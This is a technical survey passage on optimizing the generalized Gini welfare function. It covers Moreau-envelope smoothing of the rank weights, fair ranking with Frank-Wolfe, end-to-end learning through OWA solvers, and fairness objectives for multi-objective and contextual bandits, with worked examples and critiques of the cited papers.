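The GGF is the smallest weighted sum over all reorderings of the rank weights. Allowing mixtures of reorderings as well, which together form the permutahedron $\mathcal{P}(w)$, does not change this minimum, because the sum for a mixture is an average of the sums for its reorderings. The main smoothing method adds a penalty on uneven weights inside the minimum:

$$G_b(v) = \min_{y \in \mathcal{P}(w)} \Big[\sum_i y_i v_i + \frac{b}{2}\sum_i y_i^2\Big].$$

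The number $b > 0$ sets the amount of smoothing. Completing the square gives

$$\sum_i y_i v_i + \frac b2 \|y\|^2 = \frac b2 \Big\|y + \frac vb\Big\|^2 - \frac{\|v\|^2}{2b}.$$

The last term does not contain $y$, so the best weights are the point of the permutahedron closest to $-v/b$. This point, the *projection* of $-v/b$, is unique even when users tie, and its entries are the slopes of $G_b$. Projecting two points never moves them farther apart, so the weights change by at most $1/b$ times the change in utilities.

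The penalty also gives the error. The weights sum to one, so $\|y\|^2$ is at least $1/D$, and no mixture of reorderings has a larger value than $\|w\|^2$. Therefore

$$\frac{b}{2D} \;\le\; G_b(v) - \mathrm{GGF}_w(v) \;\le\; \frac{b}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

The smoothed score is always too high, but most of the error can be a constant that does not affect training. The GGF score of the best policy for $G_b$ is below the best available by at most the difference between the two bounds, $\frac b2(\|w\|^2 - \frac1D)$.

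With two users, the worse-off user's weight is one half plus the gap divided by $2b$, up to a maximum of $w_1$. For rank weights (2/3, 1/3) and $b = 1$:

| Utilities | Soft weights | GGF | Smoothed score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.000 | 1.250 | 0.250 |
| (1, 1.1) | (0.55, 0.45) | 1.033 | 1.298 | 0.264 |
| (1, 1.5) | (0.67, 0.33) | 1.167 | 1.444 | 0.278 |

The weights equal the hard weights again once the gap reaches $b(w_1 - w_2)$, which is 1/3 here. The error varies by only 0.028 across the table, and smoothing can reduce welfare by at most this same amount in this case.

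The smoothed function keeps the properties that make the GGF a fairness objective. It is concave because, for any fixed $y$, the expression in brackets is linear in the utilities. It is symmetric because reordering the users maps the permutahedron onto itself. A worse-off user has strictly more weight than a better-off one, so transferring utility from the better-off user to the worse-off one still raises the score. All the weights are at least $w_D$, so a gain to any user also raises the score. Unlike the GGF's weights, however, the smoothed function's weights depend on the scale of the utilities. If a change of units multiplies every utility by ten, $b$ must also grow tenfold to leave the weights unchanged.

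Smoothing stops the oscillation only if $b$ is large enough for the step size. In the lottery that returns (10, 0) with probability $p$ and (0, 10) otherwise, $p$ alternated between 0.45 and 0.55 without smoothing at a step size of 0.03. Near $p = 1/2$, the slope of the smoothed score is $-200(p - 1/2)/b$, so each step multiplies $p - 1/2$ by $1 - 6/b$. With $b = 12$, each step halves the distance from 1/2. With $b = 6$, one step from 0.45 lands on 0.5. With $b = 3$, the policy still alternates between 0.45 and 0.55. Halving $b$ halves the largest step size at which the policy converges.

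### Computing the soft weights

Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings*, reach the same function through the *Moreau envelope*, a standard way to smooth a function with kinks. For a GGF it is

$$G_b(v) = \max_u \Big[\mathrm{GGF}_w(u) - \frac{1}{2b}\|u - v\|^2\Big],$$

the best score available by moving from $v$ to another list $u$ and paying for the squared distance. To see that the two definitions agree, write the GGF as a minimum over $y$ and exchange the minimum and maximum. For a fixed $y$ the best list is $u = v + by$, which turns the bracket into $\sum_i y_i v_i + \frac b2\|y\|^2$. In the example with utilities (1, 1.1), the best list is (1.55, 1.55), so the two users end up level.

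This list also gives a fast way to find the weights:

1. Sort the utilities from lowest to highest.
2. Add $b\,w_k$ to the $k$-th utility in the sorted list.
3. Wherever the new list decreases, replace the neighbours that are out of order with their average, and repeat until the list no longer decreases.
4. Subtract the sorted utilities, divide by $b$, and return each weight to its user.

Step 3 is *isotonic regression*, which finds the closest non-decreasing list. The averaging procedure is called the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. Sorting takes $O(D \log D)$ operations and the regression takes $O(D)$, as *Structured Prediction with Projection Oracles* (2019) notes for permutahedra with arbitrary weights.

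Suppose three users have returns (4.1, 2, 4), the rank weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and $b = 2$. The sorted list is (2, 4, 4.1), and step 2 turns it into (3, 4.6, 4.5). The last two entries are out of order, so both are replaced by their average, 4.55. The weights from worst-off to best-off are then (0.5, 0.275, 0.225). The weights of the two nearly tied users move closer together, while the second user, whose return is far below theirs, keeps a weight of 0.5.

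In a policy-gradient program, this replaces only the line that assigns weights to users:

```
order = argsort(J)                  # users from worst to best
m = isotonic(J[order] + b * w)      # closest non-decreasing list
g[order] = (m - J[order]) / b       # soft weights
```

The program must still treat `g` as a constant when it differentiates. The gradient of $G_b$ is the weight vector `g`, so the program doesn't need to differentiate through the isotonic regression. For utilities of (1, 1.1), also differentiating the weights in $\sum_i g_i \hat J_i$ would change the effective weights from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.6, 0.4), twice as far from equal.

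The projection algorithm that Do and Usunier print fits the isotonic regression to a list with the wrong sign. For utilities (1, 1.1) and $b = 1$, it returns (2.67, 2.53), which lies outside the permutahedron. The correct output is (−0.55, −0.45). It is negative because Do and Usunier work with minus the GGF, so a program that maximizes welfare has to reverse the sign.

### Other ways to smooth a sort

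*Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (2020) uses the same projection to build soft versions of ranking and sorting. To compute soft ranks, the method divides the vector of utilities by a smoothing parameter $\varepsilon$ and projects the result onto the permutahedron of the numbers 1 to $D$. Each user's entry in the projection is that user's *soft rank*, which becomes the ordinary rank as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. *XicorAttention* (2025) uses this operation to put a rank-based correlation inside a neural network for time series.

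One way to build a GGF from soft ranks is to interpolate the rank weights at each user's soft rank, multiply them by the utilities, and differentiate through both. The resulting function is not concave, and it can penalize a gain that harms nobody. With rank weights (0.8, 0.2), $\varepsilon = 1$ and utilities (1, 1.95), the score is 1.204. If the better-off user rises to 2, the score falls to 1.200. Holding the interpolated weights constant during differentiation avoids this penalty. For evenly spaced rank weights, such as the ordinary Gini weights, the interpolated weights are exactly those of the Moreau envelope.

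Soft sorting fails in a different way. It projects a fixed, evenly spaced list, divided by $\varepsilon$, onto the permutahedron of the utilities. With two users, it returns the sorted utilities unchanged when the gap between them is below $1/\varepsilon$, so the score still has a kink where the utilities are equal. It shrinks larger gaps to $1/\varepsilon$, so a transfer between the users doesn't change the score if the gap stays above $1/\varepsilon$.

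*Optimal-transport sorting* gives each user a share of every rank, with a penalty that keeps the shares spread out. It uses a $D \times D$ matrix (*SoftJAX & SoftTorch*, 2026), whereas the projection takes on the order of $D \log D$ operations. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* also introduces an infinitely differentiable variant of the permutahedron method, but this variant cannot use the fast pooling algorithm. A policy gradient uses only first derivatives of the welfare function, so the extra smoothness helps little.

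| Surrogate for the GGF | Concave | Symmetric | Transfers raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreau envelope | yes | yes | yes |
| Rank weights interpolated at soft ranks | no | yes | yes, for two users |
| Rank weights times soft-sorted utilities | no | yes | not for large gaps |
| Optimal transport, soft shares times utilities | no | yes | yes, for two users |
| Optimal transport, minimum with the penalty included | yes | yes | yes |

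Each surrogate that stays concave is the minimum, over a set of weights, of a function linear in the utilities plus a penalty that does not depend on them. The others substitute soft quantities into the GGF formula and lose this structure.

A *linear program*, which maximizes a linear function under linear constraints, needs no smoothing at all. Ogryczak and Śliwiński (2003), in *On solving linear programs with the ordered weighted averaging objective*, write the score as the largest number $z$ that does not exceed the weighted sum for any reordering. This takes one constraint per reordering, which is far too many for sixteen users. A smaller program uses the sums $L_k$ of the $k$ lowest utilities, since

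$$L_k = \max_t \Big[k\,t - \sum_i \max(t - v_i,\, 0)\Big],$$

which leads to on the order of $D^2$ constraints. Both programs are exact and keep every property of the GGF. They require utilities that are linear in the decision, which rules out using them to train a neural network policy.

### Choosing the amount of smoothing from the noise

The soft weights equal the hard ones once the gap between two users reaches $b(w_1 - w_2)$. A reasonable choice of $b$ makes this threshold one or two times the standard deviation $s$ of the estimated gap, so that differences that could easily be noise do not fully shift the weights. An estimate of $s$ is the standard deviation of the per-episode difference between the two users' returns, divided by the square root of the number of episodes. This accounts for any correlation between the users' returns.

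For two users with independent returns, a standard deviation of 10 per episode and 100 episodes per batch, $s$ is 1.41. With rank weights (2/3, 1/3), the rule gives $b$ = 4.2 or 8.5. The last column of the table is for the earlier policy that can raise the worse-off user's return by 1 while lowering the other user's by 1.7. The GGF is highest when the gap between the two users is closed completely, and the column shows the gap at which training settles when the ranking comes from separate episodes.

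| $b$ | Gap at which hard weights return | Standard deviation of a weight at a tie | Gap at which training settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard weights) | 0 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.12 | 2.0 |
| 8.5 | 2.8 | 0.08 | 2.7 |

Smoothing at the higher setting halves the noise in the weights. It also reduces the plug-in bias at a tie from −0.19 to −0.06, measured against the smoothed score, but adds to the flattening that ranking errors cause. Noise already makes the *average* hard weight a smooth function of the true gap, so the benefit of smoothing with small batches is lower variance. When the estimates are precise, smoothing allows larger steps to converge.

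With more than two users, those at ranks $k$ and $k+1$ begin to share weight when the gap between them is below $b(w_k - w_{k+1})$. Ordinary Gini weights are evenly spaced, so this threshold is the same at every rank. With sixteen users and weights that halve at each rank, it is $b/4$ for the two worst-off users and about $b/65{,}000$ for the two best-off. It makes sense to choose $b$ to suit the worst-off users, since a swap among the best-off hardly changes the weights. With halving weights, that puts $b$ between 4 and 8 times $s$.

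Quadrupling the number of episodes halves $s$, so $b$ can be halved too. Reducing $b$ during training eventually removes the smoothing error, provided the learning rate falls along with $b$.

### Rankings for thousands of people and items

Do and Usunier apply the smoothed GGF to recommendation, where the number of utilities is far larger than in the reinforcement learning problems. Their system shows each recipient a ranked list of items. A recipient's utility is the estimated value of the items shown, with lower positions counting for less: the item in position $k$ counts $1/\log_2(1+k)$ times its value. An item's utility is its exposure, the total of these position weights over all recipients. The objective is

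$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{GGF}(\text{recipients' utilities}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{GGF}(\text{items' exposures}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two sides. The system may randomize among rankings, which makes the problem convex.

A linear program for this problem needs on the order of one variable for each recipient and each pair of items, about 12 billion for the smaller of the two main data sets. Ordinary subgradient steps would leave the set of valid ranking policies, and projecting back onto it is expensive. *Frank-Wolfe* methods avoid the projection by repeatedly solving a linear approximation of the problem and mixing the solution into the current policy. Each iteration $t$ of the algorithm has three steps:

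1. Compute the soft weights of the recipients and of the items, with the smoothing parameter set to $\beta_0/\sqrt t$.
2. For each recipient, score every item by $(1-\lambda)$ times the recipient's weight times the item's value, plus $\lambda$ times the item's weight, and rank the highest-scoring items.
3. Mix these rankings into the policy with a share of $2/(t+2)$.

The second step gives badly served recipients more of what they value and lifts items with little exposure. Plain Frank-Wolfe requires a smooth objective and may fail to converge with subgradients. If the smoothing decreases over the iterations, the gap to the best score after $T$ iterations is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt T$. Halving this bound takes four times as many iterations, compared with twice as many for smooth objectives, where the rate is $1/T$.

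The music data cover 2,000 Last.fm listeners and the 2,500 artists with the most listeners. The film data cover the 15,000 most active viewers and 15,000 most rated films in MovieLens. Matrix factorization fills in the missing preferences, and the results serve as ground truth in the experiments. Of the three baselines, one penalizes the standard deviation of exposures, another, FairRec, guarantees every item a minimum exposure, and the third maximizes a sum of concave functions of the utilities.

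The goal of the first task is high total utility for recipients and a low Gini index of item exposure. On the music data, the GGF gave the best trade-off. At a given level of inequality between artists, listeners had more utility than under FairRec or the standard-deviation penalty. The second task replaces total utility with the utility of the worst-off 25% or 50% of recipients. The GGF that put all its recipient-side weight on that group did best, and the trade-offs worsened as that weight decreased. Results on the film data were similar, although FairRec was too slow to run there. Do and Usunier present these trade-offs as curves, without a table of the gains.

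In a third experiment, the task was to recommend Twitter users to one another, using 13,000 people with at least 20 mutual follows each. Each person is both recipient and item, so a single GGF covers everyone. The GGF again gave the best trade-offs, but the standard-deviation penalty was only slightly worse at balancing total utility against the Gini index.

The GGF does better partly because each task measures the quantity that a GGF can optimize directly, as Do and Usunier acknowledge. The experiments are good evidence that the optimization works at this scale. They are weaker evidence about whether recipients would prefer the results, and they provide no evidence about errors in the estimated preferences. The method also needed more iterations than the smooth baselines, 5,000 instead of 1,000 on the music data and 50,000 instead of 5,000 on the film data.

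The comparison with hard weights is more informative about smoothing. On the music data, Frank-Wolfe with subgradients stopped improving at a worse score, while the smoothed version converged, and converged faster with a larger $\beta_0$. On the film data, the subgradient version reached the best score, but more slowly than smoothing with $\beta_0 = 1{,}000$. Such large values suit the problem because the artists' weights fall from 1 to nearly 0 in steps of 1/2,500. Even at a smoothing parameter of 100, two neighbouring artists share weight only if their exposures differ by less than 0.04.

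### Training a predictor through the optimization

In the ranking experiments, the preferences are given. *End-to-End Learning for Fair Multiobjective Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Dinh, Kotary and Fioretto, 2024) studies the case where a neural network must predict them first. The network predicts the coefficients of several objectives, and a solver picks the decision with the highest OWA under those predictions. The training score is the OWA of that decision under the true coefficients, so training has to differentiate the solver's decision with respect to the predictions.

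The best solution of a linear program usually stays at one corner of the permitted set while the predictions change slightly, and then jumps to another. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the network gets no useful signal. The paper compares two smoothing methods for this problem, which is separate from the kink in the welfare score. OWA-QP takes the linear program with one constraint per reordering and adds a quadratic penalty on its variables. (The printed formula adds the squared terms to an objective that it maximizes, but a penalty has to be subtracted.) OWA-Moreau replaces the OWA with its Moreau envelope. A further gradient step from the optimum leads back to the same point, and differentiating this condition gives a linear system for the derivatives of the decision.

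The main experiment divides money among 50 assets, using 5,000 samples based on Nasdaq prices from 2015 to 2019. Price scenarios (3, 5 or 7 of them) take the place of users, so the OWA rewards a portfolio that does well even in bad scenarios. Both smoothed methods came substantially closer to the best possible OWA than a network trained only to predict prices accurately or one trained through the solver on the plain sum. The same linear program without smoothing performed poorly. OWA-QP was slightly better than OWA-Moreau, but its number of constraints grows from 6 with 3 scenarios to 120 with 5 and 5,040 with 7, where it ran out of memory. OWA-Moreau's running time grew only linearly. Its best smoothing parameter was 0.05, from a search between 0.005 and 10. At test time, an exact objective replaced the smoothed one.

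In a second experiment, which uses the hard weights, a network trained on images of game maps must choose one path across each map for three species that move at different speeds. An exact OWA solver would be too slow, so the network predicts a single set of travel costs for an ordinary shortest-path solver, and only the training loss uses the OWA. The table shows the percentage by which each species' path was longer than its best possible one, after training on the plain sum and on the OWA.

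| Training maps | Humans: sum → OWA | Naga: sum → OWA | Dwarves: sum → OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 51.5 → 43.8 | 35.2 → 34.2 | 43.8 → 41.3 |
| 50 | 49.0 → 31.8 | 33.6 → 37.6 | 43.8 → 43.1 |
| 100 | 47.9 → 33.6 | 34.6 → 34.8 | 43.4 → 43.1 |

Humans were the worst-off species under the plain sum and gained most from the OWA. With 50 maps, the Naga lost four percentage points. With 50 or 100 maps, the dwarves barely improved and became the worst-off species by this measure.

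*Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages* (Dinh, Kotary and Fioretto, 2024) combines prediction with the ranking algorithm of Do and Usunier. Its system, SOFaiR, predicts each document's relevance to a search query, then chooses a ranking policy that balances relevance against an OWA of the exposure of different groups of documents. Smoothing appears only inside the Frank-Wolfe solver. To train the predictor, SOFaiR subtracts the best policy under the true relevance scores from the best policy under twice the predicted scores minus the true ones. This difference is a subgradient of an upper bound on the loss from prediction errors, so training doesn't require differentiating the solver.

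On search data from Microsoft and Yahoo with two groups, SOFaiR had much smaller differences in exposure than two methods that add a fairness penalty to the loss, though those methods had a better trade-off between fairness and relevance over a small range. SPOFR, an earlier method that imposes equal exposure as a constraint, was about as fair as SOFaiR but more than ten times slower on long lists. With three to seven groups, SPOFR's constraints usually had no solution. SOFaiR still worked, because an OWA in the objective raises equality only as far as the problem allows, but each improvement in fairness reduced relevance more than it did with two groups. Beyond some point, a larger fairness weight lowered relevance without making exposure more equal.

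*End-to-End Optimization and Learning of Fair Court Schedules* (Dinh, Kotary and colleagues, 2024) compares smoothed and hard weights as a training loss. A network predicts when defendants are likely to be able to attend court, and a matching algorithm assigns twelve defendants to twelve slots. When the groups were employed and unemployed defendants, training on the OWA instead of total utility reduced the shortfall from the best possible OWA by 7 percentage points. The reduction was only 1.5 points when every defendant counted separately. All the data were synthetic.

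In the employment setting, smaller smoothing parameters worked better, but even the smallest, 0.005, only matched the hard weights, so Dinh and colleagues kept the hard weights for simplicity. This does not contradict the portfolio result, because the court system uses the Moreau envelope only for the loss and differentiates its matching step by a separate method. GGF-A2C and GGF-PPO are closer to the court system, since they too need only user weights and no derivative of a solver. But the court experiment uses exact utilities for each schedule, while policy training uses noisy estimates of expected returns, so the experiment does not test the lower variance that smoothing offers in small batches. For policy training, hard weights with a decreasing learning rate are the simpler starting point, and smoothing is worth testing if the weights keep swinging between nearly tied users.

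## Bandits with a generalized Gini objective

In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of $K$ options, called *arms*, and observes a random outcome. There are no states, so a choice doesn't affect later rounds. In the version that Busa-Fekete and colleagues study, the outcome is a vector of $D$ costs, one per user. The learner doesn't know the arms' average cost vectors $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$, which contain 200 numbers if there are 20 arms and 10 users. If it did, a linear program would find the best policy, so any shortfall comes from having to estimate the averages while acting. The problem involves no critics, discounting or neural networks, so it is possible to analyse the effect of estimation errors in full.

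The target is a mixture of arms. If the learner picks arm $k$ with probability $\alpha_k$, the expected costs are $\sum_k \alpha_k \mu_k$, and the objective to minimize is

$$f(\alpha) = \mathrm{GGI}_w\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k \mu_k\Big),$$

where GGI is the cost version of the GGF. This is the welfare of expected returns, under which randomizing can beat every single choice.

*Regret* is the shortfall $f(\bar\alpha) - f(\alpha^*)$, where $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the mixtures used over $T$ rounds and $\alpha^*$ is the best mixture.

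Busa-Fekete and colleagues warn against computing the GGI of each sampled cost vector and passing that number to an ordinary bandit algorithm, because the GGI is not linear. The algorithm would estimate the expected GGI of each arm's sampled costs, so it could prefer an arm with steady costs to one with variable but lower average costs, however much data it had. An ordinary algorithm also looks for the best single arm, so with two arms that always cost (1, 0) and (0, 1), it would miss the even mixture, which has a better GGI than either arm.

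### The MO-OGDE algorithm

Busa-Fekete and colleagues' algorithm, MO-OGDE (multi-objective online gradient descent with exploration), applies gradient descent to the probabilities $\alpha$. It plays every arm once, starts from equal probabilities and then repeats these steps:

1. Draw an arm from the current mixture, observe its cost vector and update that arm's estimated mean $\hat\mu_k$.
2. Compute the estimated costs of the mixture, $\sum_k \alpha_k \hat\mu_k$, and rank the users from highest cost to lowest.
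3. Give each user the weight $g_i$ of their rank. The slope for arm $k$ is $\sum_i g_i \hat\mu_{k,i}$, the arm's estimated cost under those weights.
4. Subtract $\eta_t$ times the slopes from the probabilities, where the step size $\eta_t$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$.
5. Project the result onto the set of mixtures that give every arm a probability of at least $\eta_t/K$.

Suppose three arms have estimated costs of (0.9, 0.1), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.6), and each is played with equal probability. The mixture costs (0.57, 0.50), so the first user is worse off and $g$ = (2/3, 1/3). The slopes for the three arms are 0.63, 0.40 and 0.60. Subtracting 0.3 times the slopes from the probabilities and projecting gives (0.31, 0.38, 0.32), all above the floor of 0.1, and the estimated score improves from 0.544 to 0.535. If the estimates are right, the best mixture plays the first arm 3/7 of the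 time and the second 4/7, which costs (0.5, 0.5) and scores 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the best single arm.

The best mixture lies at a tie between expected costs, as it often does under a GGI, so the weights keep swapping. The shrinking steps and the averaging of mixtures both handle this swapping. Averaging is safe here because the average of two probability vectors is itself a policy, and its expected costs are the average of theirs.

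### Why every arm keeps a minimum probability

There is always an optimal mixture that uses at most $D$ arms, because its cost vector lies on the boundary of the region that mixtures can reach. With 20 arms and five users ($D = 5$), at least 15 arms can therefore have probability zero. Without a minimum probability for each arm, an unlucky first sample could drive a useful arm's probability to zero, and the learner would never collect the data to correct the mistake.

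The floor requires few plays. If $\eta_t = 1/\sqrt t$ and there are 20 arms, it guarantees each arm an average of about 10 plays in the first 10,000 rounds and 100 in the first million. Together, the guaranteed plays take up about 2% of the first 10,000 rounds, and this share falls as $1/\sqrt T$.

Ten plays give a poor estimate of an arm's mean cost, but the error hardly affects the mixture's estimated cost when the learner rarely plays that arm, because each arm's error is weighted by its probability. Suppose the costs have a standard deviation of 0.5. After 10,000 rounds, an arm with a steady probability of 0.5 has about 5,000 plays, so its estimated mean has a standard error of 0.007 and contributes an error of 0.0035. An arm with a steady probability of 0.001 has about 10 plays and a standard error of 0.16, but contributes only 0.00016.

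MO-OGDE controls the plug-in bias because each arm's average cost is fixed. Every sample of an arm therefore remains useful, and the bias shrinks over time.

### The regret theorem and its proof

With high probability, the regret of MO-OGDE is at most of order $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, for large enough $T$. The proof has four steps.

*Gradient descent on the estimates.* Let $f_t$ be the objective computed from the estimated means in round $t$. Each $f_t$ is convex in $\alpha$, and the weights from sorting give an exact subgradient of it. The standard analysis of online gradient descent shows that the average of $f_t(\alpha_t)$ exceeds the average of $f_t(\alpha^*)$ by at most order $1/\sqrt T$, including the loss due to the floor.

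The estimated cost $f_t(\alpha_t)$ of the mixture played in round $t$ differs from its true cost $f(\alpha_t)$ by at most a constant times the sum over arms of $\alpha_{t,k}$ times the error in $\hat\mu_k$. After $n$ plays of an arm, this error is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Over all rounds, the errors add up to about $2\sqrt{N_k}$ for an arm played $N_k$ times, and to at most $2\sqrt{KT}$ for all $K$ arms. The average difference per round is therefore of order $\sqrt{K/T}$.

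Going from the estimated to the true costs of the best mixture $\alpha^*$ is harder, because the learner may have played its arms only rarely. The floor alone guarantees on the order of $\sqrt t$ plays, which leaves an error of order $t^{-1/4}$. But the objective is piecewise linear, so a mixture's regret is at least some constant times its distance from the set of best mixtures. Low regret therefore implies that the learner has played the arms of a best mixture in a fixed proportion of rounds, and the error then falls as $1/\sqrt t$.

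*From the average score to the score of the average.* Since $f$ is convex, $f(\bar\alpha)$ is at most the average of the $f(\alpha_t)$.

The constant in the third step depends on the arms' costs and can be very small, so the theorem requires a large $T$. According to the appendix, $\ln(2T)$ must exceed a large constant that depends on the problem. If that constant were 20, $T$ would have to be above 240 million. The bound is therefore distribution-free, as Busa-Fekete and colleagues call it, only in its rate, because how large $T$ must be before it holds depends on the problem. One part of the proof also assumes a floor of $\eta_t$ for each arm, while the algorithm uses $\eta_t/K$. This error probably affects the constants and not the rate, but the theorem should not be used to calculate how many rounds a problem needs.

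### The linear-program baseline and the experiments

MO-LP, the baseline in the experiments, uses the same kind of estimates but solves for the best mixture directly with the linear program for ordered weighted averages. The program relies on the Lorenz components of the cost vector, which Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe as sums of the smallest entries. For costs, their formula needs the largest. If $M_k$ is the sum of the $k$ *largest* costs and $w_{D+1} = 0$, then

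$$\mathrm{GGI}_w(c) = \sum_{k=1}^{D} (w_k - w_{k+1})\, M_k, \qquad M_k = \min_t \Big[k\,t + \sum_i \max(c_i - t,\, 0)\Big].$$

For costs (6, 2, 4) and weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the sums of the largest entries are 6, 10 and 12, which give the correct value of 4.6. Using the sums of the smallest entries instead would give 3.4. Equal costs of (4, 4, 4) score 4, so minimizing the incorrect value would favor the unequal costs.

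The synthetic experiments had 5 or 20 arms, 5 or 10 users and halving weights, with 100 repetitions of each setting. MO-LP had lower regret in the early rounds, as expected, since it can jump to the best mixture for its current estimates while MO-OGDE moves there gradually from equal probabilities. MO-LP also needed more computation, which is also unsurprising. With 20 arms and 10 users, its linear program has about 130 variables and 100 constraints besides those that keep the probabilities valid, while an MO-OGDE update only sorts ten costs, computes twenty weighted sums and does a projection. MO-LP is the better choice when each round takes a lot of time or money, as in a physical trial, and MO-OGDE is better when rounds are quick and frequent.

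Busa-Fekete and colleagues also tested the algorithms on the control of an electric battery with four cells. The arms were ten controllers, and each choice produced a vector of 12 costs. A mixture of controllers makes sense because costs accumulate over the battery's life, so a controller that strains one cell can alternate with one that strains another. The learner only chooses among existing controllers and does not learn to control the battery itself.

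### When the best choice depends on the context

A music service should not play the same mixture of songs to everybody. In a *contextual bandit*, the learner observes information, such as features of the current listener, before it chooses an arm. MO-OGDE stores one probability per arm, so it would need a separate mixture for every possible context. It also could not optimize each mixture separately, because the GGF applies to averages over all contexts. The best choice for one listener therefore depends on what the others receive.

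Do, Dohmatob and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual bandits with concave rewards, and an application to fair ranking*, avoid this difficulty by working with the average reward vector instead of the policy. The set of average reward vectors that some policy can achieve is convex, however complicated the policies are, and the Frank-Wolfe method can move through it without knowing its shape. In terms of rewards rather than costs, each round goes as follows:

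1. Compute the users' weights $g$ from the average reward vector so far.
2. Observe the context and let an ordinary contextual bandit algorithm choose an action, treating $g$ as part of the context.
3. Observe the reward vector $r$, and give the algorithm the single reward $\sum_i g_i r_i$.
4. Update the average reward vector.

If the averages so far are (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) and the rank weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the algorithm weights a unit of reward by 0.5 when it goes to the second user and by 0.2 when it goes to the first. Each user's weight can shift as the averages change, and the resulting sequence of choices produces the mixture.

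Here the weights must come from a smoothed GGF. For example, suppose three arms have known rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), and the rank weights are (2/3, 1/3). Without smoothing, the arm that serves the worse-off user is always worth 0.67 and the third arm 0.6. The learner therefore alternates between the first two arms forever, and the average rewards approach (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0.6, 0.6). Smoothing gives tied users equal weights, so at a tie the third arm is worth 0.6 and the others 0.5. MO-OGDE does not need smoothing because it changes the arm probabilities in small steps instead of committing to one arm at a time.

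Do and colleagues use the Moreau envelope, with a smoothing parameter that shrinks as $1/\sqrt t$. They prove that the regret is at most the average regret of the underlying single-reward algorithm plus a term of order $1/\sqrt T$. The method therefore works with any contextual bandit algorithm that has a regret guarantee. One version builds on LinUCB, which assumes that rewards are linear in the features and adds a bonus to options it has little data on. This version's regret is of order $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. Another version builds on SquareCB, which works with any method of predicting rewards and randomizes its choices according to the predictions.

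The bound is loose at practical horizons. For five users with rewards between 0 and 1 and weights that each equal half the previous one, the added term alone is about $7.9/\sqrt T$ at 95% confidence with the best smoothing parameter. The term is 0.79 after 100 rounds and 0.08 after 10,000, and the maximum possible score is 1.

In the experiments, performance levelled off much sooner. Do and colleagues compared their algorithms with MOLinCB, which extends MO-OGDE to contextual bandits and was developed for Spotify, where the "users" are metrics such as clicks and streaming time. MOLinCB has neither forced exploration nor a regret guarantee. The Spotify data are not public, so they used the simulated problems designed for MOLinCB, with 50 or 200 arms, 5 or 20 metrics, weights that each halve the previous one, and 100 random seeds. The SquareCB version performed about as well as MOLinCB, and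 both converged after about 100 rounds. The LinUCB version did better with less exploration.

These simulations are an easy test. Every metric's reward is a weighted sum of the same ten features, with weights drawn between 0 and 1. An arm good for one metric therefore tends to be good for the others, with an average correlation of about 0.75 across arms. Because the metrics conflict so little and there is little need to explore, the results cannot show whether MOLinCB's lack of forced exploration would hurt it in a harder problem.

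The second experiment has a sharper conflict, between listeners' enjoyment and equal exposure for artists. It used 50 listeners and 50 artists from the Last.fm data, with ten positions per ranking and simulated clicks. The objective was average listener utility minus a multiple of the Gini index of exposure. The LinUCB version, which ranks artists by their estimated value to the listener plus a bonus for low past exposure, reached the best objective values of the algorithms tested. A heuristic that reduces the exploration bonus of overexposed artists did well for the first 10,000 rounds and then declined. After five million rounds, the LinUCB version gave listeners much higher utility at every level of inequality than FairLearn, which guarantees each artist a minimum frequency. The advantage remained in a larger test with 1,900 listeners and 2,500 artists after one million rounds.

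### Other fairness goals in recent bandit research

Much of the bandit research from 2025 and 2026 studies objectives that resemble the GGI but differ in what they compare. The closest to the GGI is *Bandit Max-Min Fair Allocation* (2025), in which the learner assigns items to agents in each round and observes only the values of the assigned items. The score is the lowest total value among the agents, which is the limit of a GGF as all the weight moves to the worst-off agent. As with welfare of expected returns, an agent who gets little in one round can be compensated in another.

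Minimum reward guarantees can also replace the welfare function. In *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (2025), the learner maximizes total reward subject to a minimum reward for each agent. The bound on the total fairness shortfall is of order $T^{3/4}$ up to logarithms, or $T^{-1/4}$ per round. This per-round bound shrinks more slowly than the one on MO-OGDE's regret, but both are upper bounds for particular algorithms, so they do not prove that guarantees are harder to learn.

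*Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) applies welfare functions across rounds instead of across the entries of a reward vector, as if each round served a different person. It covers Nash welfare and the wider family of power means, and shows that a standard algorithm with an exploration phase of adaptive length is nearly optimal. Stricter fairness requires more samples. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (2026) examines this effect for means with a negative power $-q$. The regret bound for an earlier algorithm that explores all $k$ arms uniformly grows as $k^{(q+1)/2}$, while the general lower bound grows only as $\sqrt k$. With 100 arms and the harmonic mean ($q = 1$), these factors are 100 and 10.

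Such means are hard to learn because one round with almost no reward can pull the whole score towards zero. A GGF is less sensitive, since its score is still $1 - w_1$ when one user has nothing and all the others have 1. We therefore can't infer much from these results about how many samples a GGF needs.

Two papers use *Pareto regret*, which avoids choosing a trade-off between users. *The Role of Coordinates in Pareto Regret for Adversarial Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) judges the learner by whether one fixed arm would have given every user a higher total reward. It groups the GGI with criteria suited to preferences that are specified in advance. *Are Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits Harder than Single-objective Bandits?* (2026) finds that multi-objective bandits are no harder when performance is measured by Pareto regret. Its method can commit to a single arm, which may be unfair. For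 example, an arm that always returns (1, 0) can have zero Pareto regret while giving the second user nothing, so low Pareto regret is not evidence of a good GGF score.

### What does not carry over to neural policies

MO-OGDE's guarantee relies on the objective being convex in the arm probabilities, but a GGF of expected returns is generally not concave in a network's parameters. An arm's average cost also stays fixed, so its estimate keeps improving, whereas each policy update changes the expected returns being ranked.

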